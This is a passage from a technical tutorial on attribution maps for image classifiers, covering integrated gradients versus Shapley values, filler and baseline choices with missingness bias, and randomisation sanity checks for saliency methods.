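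*Symmetric monotonicity* requires that if the output is everywhere at least as sensitive to one feature as to another, the first feature gets at least as much credit per unit of change. In the same example, both features have the same slope everywhere, so they must get equal credit per unit. Integrated gradients gives 36 per unit to each, while Shapley values violate the axiom by giving 34 per unit to $x_1$ and 46 to $x_2$.

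The rule for products divides credit in proportion to the exponents. For $x_1^{100}x_2$ with a baseline of zeros, $x_1$ gets 100/101 of the output, whereas Shapley values give each feature half. The continuity axiom extends the proportional rule to other functions that sums of such products can approximate.

### Integrated gradients or Shapley values

The six original axioms don't decide between integrated gradients and Shapley values. In the earlier example of $\min(x_1, x_2)$ at $(1, 3)$, integrated gradients gives all the credit to $x_1$ because it is the smaller value throughout the path. The Shapley calculation raises the features one at a time and averages over both orders. The first feature raised adds nothing and the second adds 1, so each gets 1/2. Symmetry doesn't rule out either answer, because the two features have different values in the image.

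Integrated gradients gives all the credit to the bottleneck feature, while the Shapley value splits it between the two features because the output needs both. The integrated gradients attribution can change abruptly. At $(2.9, 3)$ it is 2.9 and 0, but at $(3.1, 3)$ it is 0 and 3. Raising $x_1$ slightly removes all of its credit, although the function never falls when $x_1$ rises. The Shapley values move only from 1.45 each to 1.5 each. Sarpong and Commey list integrated gradients as continuous, but this example shows that continuity can fail for functions with kinks.

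Sundararajan and Najmi (2019), in *The Many Shapley Values for Model Explanation*, reduce the choice to one axiom. Both methods satisfy linearity, dummy, symmetry and affine scale invariance. Adding proportionality singles out integrated gradients. Adding *demand monotonicity* instead singles out Shapley values. It says that if a model's output never falls when a feature rises, raising that feature must not lower its attribution. The proofs had the same gap as the original claim about path methods, and non-decreasing positivity repairs them too. (For the minimum at $(5, 1)$, Sundararajan and Najmi print Shapley values of 2.5 and −1.5, but their own definition gives 1/2 each.)

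Integrated gradients and Shapley values are closely related. If each feature's change from the baseline is divided into many small steps, Shapley values can be calculated with every step treated as a separate feature. Adding the steps in random order then moves all the original features toward their final values at nearly the same rate. As the steps shrink, each feature's total approaches its integrated gradients value, provided the function is smooth. Ordinary Shapley values instead change each feature in one jump, which creates images that mix original and black pixels. Sundararajan and colleagues suspect that these images could distort the attribution map. Ordinary Shapley values are also slow to compute, since even one order takes 10,000 model runs for an image of 100 by 100 pixels.

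### Several different Shapley values

Shapley values are unique only once every subset of features has a value, and there are several ways to define the value of a subset. Sundararajan and Najmi compare three. *Baseline Shapley*, used in all the examples so far, sets missing features to their baseline values. *Random baseline Shapley* averages the results over many baselines. The *conditional* version keeps the known features fixed and averages the model's output over the data that match them.

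The conditional version can break the dummy axiom. In one of their examples, the model returns $y^2$ and ignores $x$. Almost all the data are split evenly between $(x, y) = (1, 1)$ and $(1, 2)$, with a very rare case of $(5, 5)$. The output for the rare case is 25, against an average of about 2.5. Knowing either $x = 5$ or $y = 5$ identifies this case and raises the expected output by 22.5, so the two features split the credit equally, with 11.25 each. Similarly, if sea surrounds most ships in a dataset, the conditional version can credit the sea even when the classifier uses only the ship.

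Sundararajan and Najmi saw this with a linear model of diabetes progression that ignored seven of its ten inputs. The conditional version of Shapley values gave all seven non-zero attributions. This is a defect if the goal is to find which inputs the model uses, but less of a defect if the goal is to find what each input reveals about the prediction. Sarpong and Commey therefore recommend that anyone who reports Shapley values name the version used.

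Approximations can violate other axioms. Deep SHAP applies Shapley values layer by layer instead of to the whole network. Suppose a network computes $x_1x_2x_3$, with a baseline of zeros and an input of ones. Deep SHAP gives the three inputs 1/4, 1/4 and 1/2 if the network multiplies $x_1$ and $x_2$ first, but 1/2, 1/4 and 1/4 if it multiplies $x_2$ and $x_3$ first. This violates both implementation invariance and symmetry, whereas the Shapley values for the whole function are 1/3 each.

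### Six methods compared

The table below applies to signed gradients, occlusion with one-pixel patches, and RISE with unlimited independent masks. For LIME, it applies when the model is evaluated on every subset of regions and the fit uses all of them without a penalty. "Shapley" means baseline Shapley.

| Method | Sensitivity | Dummy | Implementation invariance | Completeness | Linearity | Symmetry | Reason for each failure |
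|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient | No | Yes | Yes | No | Yes | Yes | The slope is zero where the output has levelled off, and slopes at one point need not add up to the total change |
| Occlusion | Yes | Yes | Yes | No | Yes | Yes | It tests a pixel only with all others present, so it misses duplicated evidence and double counts joint evidence |
| RISE | No | No | Yes | No | Yes | Yes | It never subtracts the average output when the pixel is hidden, so its scores are not changes in output |
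| LIME | Yes | No | Yes | No | Yes | Yes | Its distance weights can give an ignored region credit, and a linear formula need not match the output at either end |
| Integrated gradients | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | |
| Shapley | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | |

RISE violates the dummy axiom because it gives the ignored pixel in Model A a score of 3/4. It also violates sensitivity, but less often. For the model $1 - x_1$, suppose $x_1 = 1$ in the picture and every other pixel equals the baseline. The output is 0 whenever the mask shows $x_1$, so $x_1$ scores 0, while the ignored pixels score 1/2. Softmax probabilities are never exactly zero, so with them RISE cannot give a pixel that matters a score of 0, but it also gives a positive score to every pixel that doesn't matter.

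LIME's failures also show up on Model A. Suppose the weight of a subset is 1 with nothing hidden, 1/2 with one pixel hidden, 1/16 with two and 1/512 with all three, which follows LIME's exponential formula if distance is the number of hidden pixels. The fitted coefficients are about 0.127, 0.127 and 0.016, so the ignored pixel gets a little credit and the total is 0.27 instead of 1. Sundararajan and colleagues also object that LIME may violate sensitivity because its samples may never leave a flat part of the function. This objection applies to versions that make small changes to the input. The usual image version switches regions off completely, so it detects the effect when only one region differs from the filler.

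With commonly used settings, these methods violate more axioms than the table shows. Occlusion with larger patches violates dummy and symmetry, and RISE can too because it uses coarse grids. LIME violates linearity when it first selects a few important regions, because the selection depends on the model. Any method that scores whole superpixels, including KernelSHAP, gives a pixel that has no effect on the output the score of the region around it.

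### Questions the axioms leave open

Integrated gradients satisfies all six axioms and still produces grainy maps. The axioms restrict how a method divides up a change in output, but they do not make every feature of the resulting map informative. Sundararajan and colleagues therefore claim too much when they conclude that their approach rules out artefacts caused by the attribution method.

The axioms also do not determine which question the map answers. Integrated gradients and Shapley values both give Models A and B the same map, so a user cannot learn from either method whether the label would stay the same without $x_1$. A later theorem shows that completeness and linearity can even make a map misleading about such questions.

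*Explaining Deep Neural Networks* (2020) describes a similar conflict between Shapley values and minimal sufficient subsets, the smallest sets of features that are enough for the prediction. It treats both as equally valid kinds of explanation. Minimal sufficient subsets distinguish Model A from Model B, but they do not measure how much of the output each pixel accounts for.

Lundstrom and Razaviyayn doubt that a single best attribution method exists, since no cost-sharing method can satisfy every desirable property. They suggest choosing a method for each problem by the less common axioms it satisfies, such as proportionality. This helps a user who wants to divide a score among the inputs. To find out whether a region was necessary, a user can instead test it directly by removing it and running the classifier again, but they must first decide what to put in its place.

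## Choosing what stands in for a missing pixel

Every pixel in an image must have a value, so a method that removes a region has to fill it with something. *REVEX* (2024), a framework for explaining video classifiers, lists the usual choices: RISE fills with black, occlusion with grey, and LIME with the mean colour of the region it hides.

Any filler can change the output through its own appearance. Suppose covering a patch of sky with black lowers the score for "kite" from 0.9 to 0.6. The network may have been using the sky, or the black square alone may have lowered the score. Researchers call the second effect missingness bias, and an attribution map does not separate it from the first.

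### Common fillers

| Filler | For | Against |
|---|---|---|
| Black | Simple and repeatable | Hard edges, and black objects count as already missing |
| Grey or the dataset's mean colour | Closer to the average picture | Still a flat shape with edges, and blind to objects of that colour |
| Mean colour of the region | Fits the picture's own colours | Keeps the colour, which may be the evidence |
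| Blur | Removes fine detail without adding a new colour | Leaves broad shapes and colours in place |
| Random noise | No single colour stands for absence | Adds a texture that photographs rarely contain, and varies between runs |
| Content from a generative model | Looks like an ordinary picture | Can restore the evidence or add new evidence |

Filling a region with its mean colour can preserve the colour information that the classifier uses. For the rim of a stop sign, the filler is red, the colour that mattered most to the classifier Hatakeyama and colleagues tested.

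*IBO* (2024), a paper on microscope slides, describes two fillers between flat colour and full infill. One draws the missing pixels from the image's own histogram of brightness values. The other, noisy linear imputation, estimates each missing pixel from its visible neighbours and adds a little noise. Innani and colleagues warn that a solid patch on a slide doesn't look like real tissue and distorts the attribution map.

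### Blacked-out squares and crossword puzzles

In *Missingness Bias in Model Debugging*, Jain, Salman and colleagues (2022) measured how strongly fillers affect a classifier. They divided 10,000 ImageNet photographs into squares of 16 by 16 pixels and ran a ResNet-50 on them with more and more squares blacked out. They tested three removal orders: random, most salient first and least salient first.

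When half of each photograph was blacked out at random, the network's predictions were concentrated in a few unrelated classes such as maze, crossword puzzle and carton. The network seems to have classified the mask, since a photograph covered in black squares looks a little like a crossword. Its labels also changed quickly when the least salient squares were blacked out first. Once a quarter of the picture was missing, most of the new labels were only distantly related to the old ones in WordNet, a database that arranges words by meaning.

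Filling the squares with the dataset's mean colour, one random colour per picture or a random colour per pixel gave results close to those for black. Blurring the squares instead caused less bias, but the team could still roughly tell what a completely blurred photograph showed, so the blur had not removed the evidence. Very large squares also caused less bias than small ones.

These results apply most directly to LIME, which hides many regions in each test. The team made LIME maps with eight filler colours, setting red, green and blue each to either zero or full strength, and compared the top-ranked squares for all 28 pairs of colours. For the ResNet-50, two maps of the same picture made with different colours agreed little more than two random maps did. Six of the eight are vivid colours that few people would choose, such as pure magenta, so maps made with black and grey may agree better.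 Even so, a LIME map of a network like this one needs to be checked against a map made with a second filler.

Occlusion with a 64 by 64 pixel patch hides only about 8% of a 224 by 224 image, so there is less scope for this kind of bias. The study did not test RISE, which hides about half the image but uses larger cells with soft edges.

### Leaving patches out altogether

A vision transformer can do without filler, because each of its patch tokens encodes its own position and its layers accept any number of tokens. Jain and colleagues simply deleted the tokens of the missing patches. The small transformer they tested, ViT-S, kept its original label even with large parts of the picture gone. When the label changed, the new one was usually close in meaning to the original, as when "flatworm" became "sea slug".

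Its LIME maps also agreed perfectly across filler colours, but only because the calculation uses no filler colour, so the agreement is not evidence that the maps are faithful. Blacking out squares biased the transformer more than deleting tokens did, but much less than it biased the ResNet-50, so part of the benefit came from the type of network.

Retraining the ResNet-50 with a random half of the squares blacked out largely removed the effect, and the network kept its predicted labels far longer as squares were removed. However, a map of the retrained network explains that network, which may rely on different evidence from the original. This does not matter if the retrained network is the one in use.

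Deleting tokens requires access to the network's code and works only on whole patches. It cannot be used with Fong and Vedaldi's learned masks, which must be able to obscure a region partially.

### Results for vision transformers since 2022

Later work on ordinary photographs supports the finding that transformers tolerate missing patches. *Token-Based Detection of Spurious Correlations in Vision Transformers* (2025) shows pictures that transformers still classify correctly with some tokens removed, while a ResNet-50 mislabels the masked versions. In *Vision Transformers Need More Than Registers* (2026), masking more than half of a picture's patches, mostly background ones, did not lower the accuracy of ViT-B/16, a larger transformer, and could raise it by 1.2 percentage points. Masking mostly foreground patches cut accuracy sharply.

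The same type of transformer did worse on medical scans. In *Missingness Bias Calibration in Feature Attribution Explanations*, Sridhar, Xue and Wong (2026) trained one to find brain tumours, and black patches pushed its predictions towards "healthy" even when the tumour remained visible. A transformer that copes with masked photographs of animals can therefore still fail on masked scans, so users have reason to measure the bias on their own data.

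One way to do so is to compare how often the network predicts each class on masked pictures, $q_c$, with how often it does on intact ones, $p_c$:

$$\text{bias} = \sum_c q_c \log \frac{q_c}{p_c}$$

If a network classifies half of the intact scans as healthy but 90% of the masked ones, the bias is $0.9\log 1.8 + 0.1\log 0.2 \approx 0.37$. The bias is zero when the two frequencies are equal. However, a mask that hides a tumour should make "healthy" more likely, and the formula counts that change as bias too. Sridhar and colleagues partly address this weakness by showing that the skew remained when they avoided masking the central patches, where tumours are most likely to be.

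Their remedy, MCal, leaves the network unchanged and corrects its logits $z$ to $Wz + b$. It fits $W$ and $b$ so that a masked picture gets the label the network gave to the intact one. In their tests, MCal often reduced the bias more than retraining or altering the transformer to ignore masked patches did. Filling with the mean colour gave inconsistent results.

MCal takes little compute, but its correction has two problems as a basis for attribution. It pushes predictions toward the original label even when the mask has hidden the tumour, so it can also cancel a real loss of evidence. And if the same correction applies to every picture, only $W$ can change a map of logits, because occlusion, LIME and KernelSHAP all depend on differences between scores, and $b$ cancels out of those.

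### Infill that puts the evidence back

A generative model can fill masked pixels with plausible content, which avoids strange-looking inputs. *Inpainting the Gaps* (2024) found that maps for vision transformers highlighted the masked pixels themselves, but stopped doing so when those pixels were infilled. In medicine, infilling can also make the comparison easier to interpret. *Photorealistic Inpainting for Perturbation-based Explanations in Ecological Monitoring* (2025) cites work that replaced lesions with realistic healthy tissue, so that a scan could be compared with the same scan without the lesion.

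As with Prediction Difference Analysis, a good filler can restore the evidence it was supposed to remove. *Back to the Baseline* (Picard, Boissin and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a classifier that recognises huskies by the snow behind them. If the snow is removed, the infill model fills the gap with more snow, so the score hardly changes. If the dog is removed, the infill model puts snow there too, which adds evidence for "husky". The resulting map would hide the classifier's reliance on snow, the shortcut the user most needs to find.

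Infill models also have trouble with large gaps. *A Meaningful Perturbation Metric for Evaluating Explainability Methods* (2025) removes at most half of the image, because its infill model often added another object when more was missing. It also removes pixels in patches of 16 pixels, because the model handles scattered single pixels badly.

Picard and colleagues argue that a filler should remove information while keeping the picture close to the network's training data. They tested 11 fillers, including flat colours, noise, shuffled pixels and filtered images, on a ResNet and a vision transformer. None of the fillers did both, and those that removed the most information also moved the picture furthest from the training data. With most of the fillers, the networks confidently predicted particular classes even when the picture was nothing but filler, so a patch that looks empty to a person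 can be evidence for a label.

Their alternative is a filler made for each network. They search for an image that brings the features entering the network's last layer as close to zero as possible, while keeping the mix of coarse and fine detail typical of photographs. This filler gave a better trade-off than the other 11 and looked very different for different networks. However, the search may not find the best image, and an image that produces no features as a whole may still produce some when only a patch of it is placed in a photograph.

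### A black baseline and a collapsed lung

Integrated gradients uses no patches, but its baseline plays the same role as a filler. The formula multiplies each pixel's average slope along the path by $x_i - x'_i$, so a pixel with the same value in the image and the baseline scores zero whatever its slope, as every black pixel does when the baseline is black.

This matters for a collapsed lung. Air escapes into the space between the lung and the chest wall, and air is dark on an X-ray, so the telling region is a dark one. Take a simplified classifier $F = 1 - x$, where $x$ is the brightness of one pixel in that region and a high output means "collapsed". The slope is −1 everywhere, so the attribution is $x' - x$:

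| Baseline $x'$ | Output on the baseline | Attribution if $x = 0$ | Attribution if $x = 0.1$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Black, 0 | 1 | 0 | −0.1 |
| Grey, 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.4 |
| White, 1 | 0 | 1 | 0.9 |

With the black baseline, the pixel that decides the diagnosis receives zero attribution. A nearly black pixel counts against a collapsed lung because it is slightly brighter than the baseline. All six attributions pass the sum check, so that check cannot detect the problem, but running the classifier on the baseline can. The output is 1, which means this network classifies a black image as a clear case of collapse, so black is not a neutral starting point.

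Occlusion has the same problem, since covering a black region with a black patch changes nothing. A patch of any other flat colour likewise fails on objects of that colour. If zero represents the average training colour rather than black, a map made with a baseline of zeros misses regions of that average colour instead.

Sturmfels, Lundberg and Lee (2020), in *Visualizing the Impact of Feature Attribution Baselines*, found that integrated gradients with a black baseline left the black parts of a killer whale unmarked in a photograph. They also point out that this follows from the purpose of a baseline, since a black pixel should get no credit if black stands for absence. Using a black baseline is therefore a mistake when black carries meaning in the image.

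### Other baselines, and averages over many

Sturmfels and colleagues compared four alternatives to a flat colour:

- The *maximum distance* baseline moves every pixel value to whichever end of the brightness range is further away. No pixel can match its baseline, but the result resembles a harsh negative of the picture and so still contains much of its information.
- A *blurred* copy is closer to what people mean by missing information. It favours fine detail, because a pixel in a smooth area hardly changes when blurred and so gets little credit.
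- *Uniform noise* gives each pixel a random value. Some pixels will match their baseline by chance and lose their credit.
- *Gaussian noise* adds random changes to the picture itself, with the same risk.

Xu and colleagues argue that blur adds no artefacts when it defines the whole path, as in Blur IG. Jain and colleagues found bias from blurred squares, but they placed those squares inside sharp photographs, whereas Blur IG blurs the whole picture evenly. Smooth areas are still a problem. The middle of a large, evenly dark air space on an X-ray looks much the same after blurring, so most of the credit would go to its edge.

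Averaging over many baselines reduces the effect of chance matches. *Expected gradients* usually draws the baselines from the training pictures:

$$\mathrm{EG}_i = \mathbb{E}_{x',\,\alpha}\left[(x_i - x'_i)\,\frac{\partial F\big(x' + \alpha(x - x')\big)}{\partial x_i}\right]$$

Each step of expected gradients picks a random training picture $x'$ and a random number $\alpha$ between 0 and 1. It computes the gradient at the point a fraction $\alpha$ of the way from $x'$ to the picture being explained, then multiplies it by the difference in pixel values between the two pictures. The attribution map is the average of these products over many steps. Its attributions add up to the model's output on the explained picture minus its average output on the training pictures.

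With expected gradients, choosing a baseline means choosing which images to average over. Suppose the X-ray pixel has a brightness of 0.5 in the 90% of training scans that are healthy and 0 in the 10% that show a collapsed lung. For a new scan with $x = 0$, expected gradients gives the pixel an attribution of $0.9 \times 0.5 = 0.45$. If the baselines come only from healthy scans, the attribution is 0.5, which is easier to explain to a doctor because the patient is compared only with healthy ones.

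Expected gradients also needs more samples than integrated gradients to pass the sum check; Sturmfels and colleagues used 500. *Local Path Integration for Attribution (2023)* criticises expected gradients for often overrating irrelevant background. This may be partly because a photograph differs from a random training picture almost everywhere, so the factor $x_i - x'_i$ in the formula is near zero for very few pixels. The blends are also unnatural, since a picture halfway between a dog and a bus looks like a double exposure.

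Sturmfels and colleagues compared baselines by removing the top-ranked pixels from 1,000 correctly classified photographs and recording how fast the logit fell. Training pictures and uniform noise did better than most of the other baselines. The blurred baseline did equally well when the test also removed pixels by blurring them, so the ranking depended partly on how the test replaced pixels. Sturmfels and colleagues did not name a best baseline. Sarpong and Commey cite their article when advising that a zero baseline is almost always wrong for pictures and that a blurred or mean picture is more appropriate, but the article's own conclusion is less firm.

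### Unnatural pictures or misplaced credit

Researchers disagree about whether a filler should make the altered picture look like one that could really occur. Those in favour argue that a network's output on a photograph full of black squares reflects how it extrapolates beyond its training, not how it handles real pictures. Sarpong and Commey describe how a dishonest developer could exploit this difference. In their attack, Slack and colleagues train a model that discriminates on real data but appears unbiased on the unnatural inputs that LIME and KernelSHAP create.

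Critics argue that a realistic filler relies on information about the data that the model may not use. The map can then assign importance to a feature the model does not use, as the conditional Shapley values did in the earlier diabetes example.

Suppose a picture has two pixels that are always equal in the training data, both 0 in half of the pictures and both 1 in the other half. Three models output $x_1$, $x_2$ and $x_1x_2$. All three give the same output on every picture that can occur, and they differ only on $(0, 1)$ and $(1, 0)$.

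To explain the picture $(1, 1)$ with Shapley values, one filler copies the missing pixels from a random training picture, whatever the visible pixel shows. The other uses the visible pixel to fill in the missing one, so it always makes them equal:

| Model | Filler that ignores the visible pixel | Realistic filler |
|---|---|---|
| $x_1$ | 1/2, 0 | 1/4, 1/4 |
| $x_2$ | 0, 1/2 | 1/4, 1/4 |
| $x_1x_2$ | 1/4, 1/4 | 1/4, 1/4 |

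In the first row, the realistic filler gives $x_2$ half the credit although the model does not use it. The filler infers $x_1 = 1$ from $x_2 = 1$, which raises the expected output from 1/2 to 1. Occlusion with the realistic filler does even worse. It assigns 0 to both pixels because, when either pixel is hidden, the filler restores it from the other.

The first filler separates the three models, but only by running them on pictures that never occur. If the pixels were always equal, nobody could tell the models apart by using them. The difference starts to matter when the correlation breaks, for instance when a hospital buys a new scanner and its text marker no longer appears on the scans of sicker patients. Fillers that break correlations are therefore better for finding out what the network relies on, and so how it might fail elsewhere, but the user then has to try several of them to check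 for missingness bias. Realistic fillers are better for measuring what a region adds to the rest of the picture.

Sturmfels and colleagues describe a choice between being "true to the model" and "true to the data". Sarpong and Commey favour realistic fillers as the principled answer to unnatural inputs, but add that these introduce a second model that itself needs validating. For tabular data, they recommend the opposite default, a filler that ignores correlations.

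### What a published map should state

Sarpong and Commey count a map's dependence on its baseline as a failure only if the researcher leaves the baseline unstated or presents the map as the only correct one. They propose a ten-item reporting checklist, which is not an agreed standard, and fill it in for integrated gradients on a ResNet-50:

| Item | What to state | Sample entry |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Model and output | ResNet-50, logit of the predicted class |
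| 2 | Features and display | Single pixels |
| 3 | Baseline | Blurred copy, with a blur width (standard deviation) of 30 pixels |
| 4 | Meaning of a missing feature | Replacement by that one baseline |
| 5 | Path or sampling | Straight line, 200 steps |
| 6 | Axioms | Sensitivity, dummy, implementation invariance, completeness, linearity, symmetry |
| 7 | Approximation error and randomness | Under 1%, compared with 2,000 steps |
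| 8 | Whether the map changes when the weights are randomised | It does |
| 9 | Faithfulness and stability scores | Insertion score 0.74, maximum sensitivity 0.18 |
| 10 | Known ways to fail | Saturation, unnatural pictures along the path |

The second item also covers display choices such as absolute values, clipping and smoothing, which the sample entry leaves out. For a perturbation method, the fourth item should name the filler and the fifth should give the number and kind of masks. If a filler or baseline is described as "zero", the report should also state what colour zero stands for after preprocessing.

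The checklist does not include the model's output on the baseline. Computing that output takes one run of the classifier, and in the X-ray example it would have immediately revealed the problem with the black baseline.

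## Checking that a map depends on the trained model

A heat map can look convincing even if it has little to do with what the classifier has learned. In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2018), Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues compared attribution maps with the output of an edge detector, which marks sharp changes in brightness without using a classifier. Some of the maps looked strikingly similar to that output. An edge drawing of a bird outlines the bird, so a viewer expecting an explanation may mistake it for one. Adebayo and colleagues therefore proposed two tests that remove what the network has learned and check whether the map changes.

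### Random weights and shuffled labels

The *weight randomisation test* destroys the learned weights step by step:

1. Compute the map of a picture with the trained network.
2. Replace the weights of the layer nearest the output with random numbers and compute the map again.
3. Do the same to the next layer down, keeping the earlier replacements, until no learned weights remain.
4. Measure how similar each new map is to the original.

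A variant randomises one layer at a time and leaves all the others trained.

The *label randomisation test* shuffles the labels of the training pictures and trains a second network of the same design until it gets more than 95% of the shuffled labels right. This network can only memorise the labels, so it does no better than chance on new pictures. If its maps resemble those of the network trained on the true labels, the maps give no information about how the pictures relate to those labels. This test requires a full training run, while the weight test requires only a few extra maps.

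Both tests need a measure of similarity. Rank correlation compares the order in which two maps rank the pixels. It is 1 for the same order and about 0 for unrelated ones, and it can use either the signed attributions or their absolute values. Structural similarity (SSIM) compares two small patches, one from the same place in each map:

$$\text{SSIM} = \frac{k + 2\,m\,m'}{k + m^2 + m'^2}\cdot\frac{q + 2c}{q + v + v'}$$

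Here $m$ and $m'$ are the averages of the two patches, $v$ and $v'$ are their variances, $c$ is their covariance, and $k$ and $q$ are constants. The score is 1 when the patches are identical.

### Which methods passed

Adebayo and colleagues tested Inception v3 on ImageNet photographs and smaller networks on pictures of handwritten digits and clothing:

| Method | Random weights | Shuffled labels |
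|---|---|---|
| Plain gradient | Map changes | Map changes |
| Grad-CAM | Map changes | Map changes and breaks up |
| Guided Backpropagation | Map stays almost the same | Map still highlights plausible parts |
| Integrated gradients | Outline stays, signs become unrelated | Outline stays, signs change |

Guided Backpropagation computes a gradient but discards negative signals at every ReLU on the way back, which produces crisp maps. It failed the check on every network and dataset tested. Adebayo and colleagues cite theoretical work by Nie and colleagues, who found that the method partly reconstructs the input image.

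Whether Grad-CAM passes depends on the measure. The paper counts it as a pass, but by structural similarity on Inception v3, its maps stayed about as close to the originals as those of Guided Backpropagation.

The integrated gradients map for a photograph of a junco, a small bird, still showed the bird after the weights in several blocks of layers were randomized. Structural similarity and the rank correlation of absolute values also indicated that the map resembled the original, but the rank correlation of signed values fell to zero almost as soon as the top layers were randomized.

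### Why the outline of the bird survives

Randomising the weights scrambles the slopes in the integrated gradients formula but leaves the factor $x_i - x'_i$ alone. For a linear model with a black baseline, the attribution is simply $w_i x_i$. Take four pixels and weights that are all 1 or −1:

| | Pixel 1 | Pixel 2 | Pixel 3 | Pixel 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brightness | 0 | 0.1 | 0.8 | 1 |
| Trained weights | 1 | 1 | −1 | 1 |
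| **Trained map** | **0** | **0.1** | **−0.8** | **1** |
| Random weights | −1 | −1 | 1 | 1 |
| **Random map** | **0** | **−0.1** | **0.8** | **1** |

Taking absolute values turns each map into the picture itself, so the rank correlation between them is 1. When the signs are kept, the correlation is 0.2, and it averages zero over all choices of the random signs. A plain gradient map would show only the weights.

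The effect is strongest for handwritten digits, where the background is black. Every background pixel matches the baseline and scores exactly zero for any network, so the digit stands out even for a network trained on shuffled labels.

Plain gradients can trace edges in a network with random weights too. Adebayo and colleagues analysed a network that slides one 3 by 3 filter over the picture, applies ReLU and adds up the results. The gradient at a pixel is the sum of the filter weights that connect it to active ReLUs. In an evenly coloured area, the same ReLUs are active around every pixel, so the gradient is the same throughout. The pattern of active ReLUs is different near edges, so they show up in the map.

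Sundararajan and Taly replied in 2018 that integrated gradients passes the weight test if one compares signed maps, and Sarpong and Commey list it as passing without that condition. That is accurate for signed maps, but taking absolute values discards the signs, which depended most on the training. Integrated gradients maps used to debug a network should therefore keep the signs and show them in different colours.

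### Pictures with only one thing in them

Yona and Greenfeld (2021), in *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, argue that the choice of pictures and task can decide the outcome of the check. Each picture in MNIST, the standard collection of handwritten digits, contains only a digit. A correct map for the trained network highlights the digit, but an untrained network may also respond mainly to the digit, so the two networks' maps can look alike even if the attribution method works perfectly. Many ImageNet photographs raise the same problem because they show a single centred object. In causal inference terms, the task is a confounder because it determines both what the trained network learns and which pictures the check uses.

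They designed tasks for which the trained and untrained maps ought to differ:

- Half of the digits lose their bottom half, and the network has to say whether a digit is complete.
- A digit may share the picture with a rectangle or a circle. One network has to name the digit and another the added shape.
- Two photographs appear side by side, such as an espresso and a baboon, and only objects from one group of classes, here the espresso, determine the label.

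On the digit-and-shape and paired-photograph tasks, Guided Backpropagation and plain gradients both highlighted the object that determined the label. For the espresso and baboon, the trained network's maps marked only the espresso, while a random network's maps marked both. On the task with halved digits, Guided Backpropagation also gave clearly different maps for trained and random networks.

The evidence is a set of example maps for two methods, without similarity scores. It shows that Guided Backpropagation does not ignore the weights altogether. This does not help someone with an ordinary photograph, because the method still produces nearly the same map for a trained network and a random one. Yona and Greenfeld conclude that the test, when done carefully, may be too weak to distinguish between existing methods.

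Their digit-and-shape experiment also suggests a more demanding check than randomizing the weights. Both networks are accurate and receive the same images, so a useful map has to show which of the two tasks each network performs.

### Why a faithful map may change only a little

Binder, Weber and colleagues (2022), in *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks*, agree that a map should depend on the weights. They object to ranking methods by how much their maps change as the weights are randomised from the output layer down. Their objections concern both the similarity measure and the network.

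SSIM gives noisy maps good scores in this test. For patches with fixed averages and covariance of zero or more, the expected SSIM is provably closest to zero when the covariance is zero. The last factor in the formula is then $q/(q + v + v')$, which is tiny unless the maps are nearly flat. A program that ignored the classifier and output new random numbers each time would therefore get an almost perfect score. Gradients in deep ReLU networks resemble noise, which may explain some of their success in the test.

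The network itself also changes less than one might think. Write it as $g(\phi(x))$, where $\phi$ is the lower part, still trained, and $g$ is the randomised upper part. Binder and colleagues give three reasons why a faithful map should keep some of its structure:

- If $\phi$ does not respond to a pixel, neither does $g(\phi(x))$, whatever the weights in $g$. A faithful map gives that pixel a score near zero before and after.
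- Strong signals from $\phi$ tend to dominate the output even under random weights. Suppose two equally large groups of signals enter a neuron and those in one group are at least ten times as strong. If the strong group's total contribution is positive, the weak group matches it in at most about 3% of random draws.
- Some networks have skip connections, which carry signals around a layer unchanged. When the team randomised single layers of a ResNet-34, the 1,000 logits remained correlated with the original ones, so a faithful map ought to stay similar too.

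A method can then score better only by becoming less faithful, for instance by adding noise. In line with this, Guided Backpropagation did worse than plain gradients and integrated gradients under randomisation but clearly better in a test that blurred the highest-ranked regions. Binder and colleagues acknowledge that the blurring test also has weaknesses.

They conclude that the similarity score can show only whether randomisation affects the map, and should not be used to rank methods that pass. Their argument is strongest while some trained layers remain. It is a weaker defence of a map that looks the same after every layer has been randomised, because no learned features are left to preserve.

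Passing the tests therefore shows only that the map depends on the weights. Sarpong and Commey call the tests necessary but not sufficient, since a method can pass both and still be uninformative. A failure means that, for the images and display method used, a viewer could not tell a trained network's map from a random network's. Checking whether the logits changed and repeating the comparison with signed attributions can help show whether the attribution method is at fault.

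### Tests on newer networks

Work from 2025 and 2026 has extended the weight test to vision transformers, with mixed results. In *Dynamic Accumulated Attention Map for Interpreting Evolution of Decision-Making in Vision Transformer* (2025), randomising the attention layers of a small transformer destroyed the proposed method's maps. In *Disentangling Visual Transformers*, Jeanneret, Simon and Jurie (2025) tested a transformer designed to produce a map directly. They found that after randomisation, its maps had a correlation below 0.5 with the originals, which they count as a large change.

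*Playing the Network Backward* (2026) reports a rank correlation of 0.454 for one method on a fully randomised ViT-B/16 and treats it as a failure. There is no agreed threshold, so a claim that a method "passes" means little unless it includes the score and the measure used.

Whether a map passes this check can depend on the similarity measure used. *Hidden Monotonicity* (2026) randomised the last three layers of VGG16 and tested a method called SplitLRP. The rank correlation was about 1.00, which suggests that nothing had changed, but the structural similarity was only about 0.45 to 0.56.

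Cosine similarity, which treats each map as a long list of numbers and compares their directions, is a poor choice for maps without negative values. On a medical transformer, *qZACH-ViT* (2026) found that RISE maps kept a cosine close to 1 after full randomisation, although their ranking of the patches deteriorated. The average score that RISE adds to every pixel can keep the cosine high. The RISE map is 1, 1, 3/4 for Model A, $\min(1, x_1 + x_2)$, and 3/4, 1, 1 for $\min(1, x_2 + x_3)$. Their cosine is 0.98, although the models share only one relevant pixel. With the Banzhaf correction, the maps become 1/2, 1/2, 0 and 0, 1/2, 1/2, and the cosine falls to 0.5.

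Another version of the test avoids comparing the maps pixel by pixel. *On the Effectiveness of Methods and Metrics for Explainable AI* (2025), a study of satellite and aerial pictures, uses a score based on the complexity $\xi$ of a map:

$$\frac{\xi(\text{map of the random network}) - \xi(\text{map of the trained network})}{\xi(\text{map of the trained network})}$$

If complexity rises from 4 to 5, the score is 0.25. Pure noise no longer gets the best score, because its complexity is about the same before and after randomization, which gives a score around zero. But a method could produce a more scattered map for the random network and still misdescribe the trained one.

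The same study compares the map for the target class with the map for another class, without changing the weights. This check is quick to do on any network, and a method that gives both classes the same map cannot explain why the network scored one class higher.

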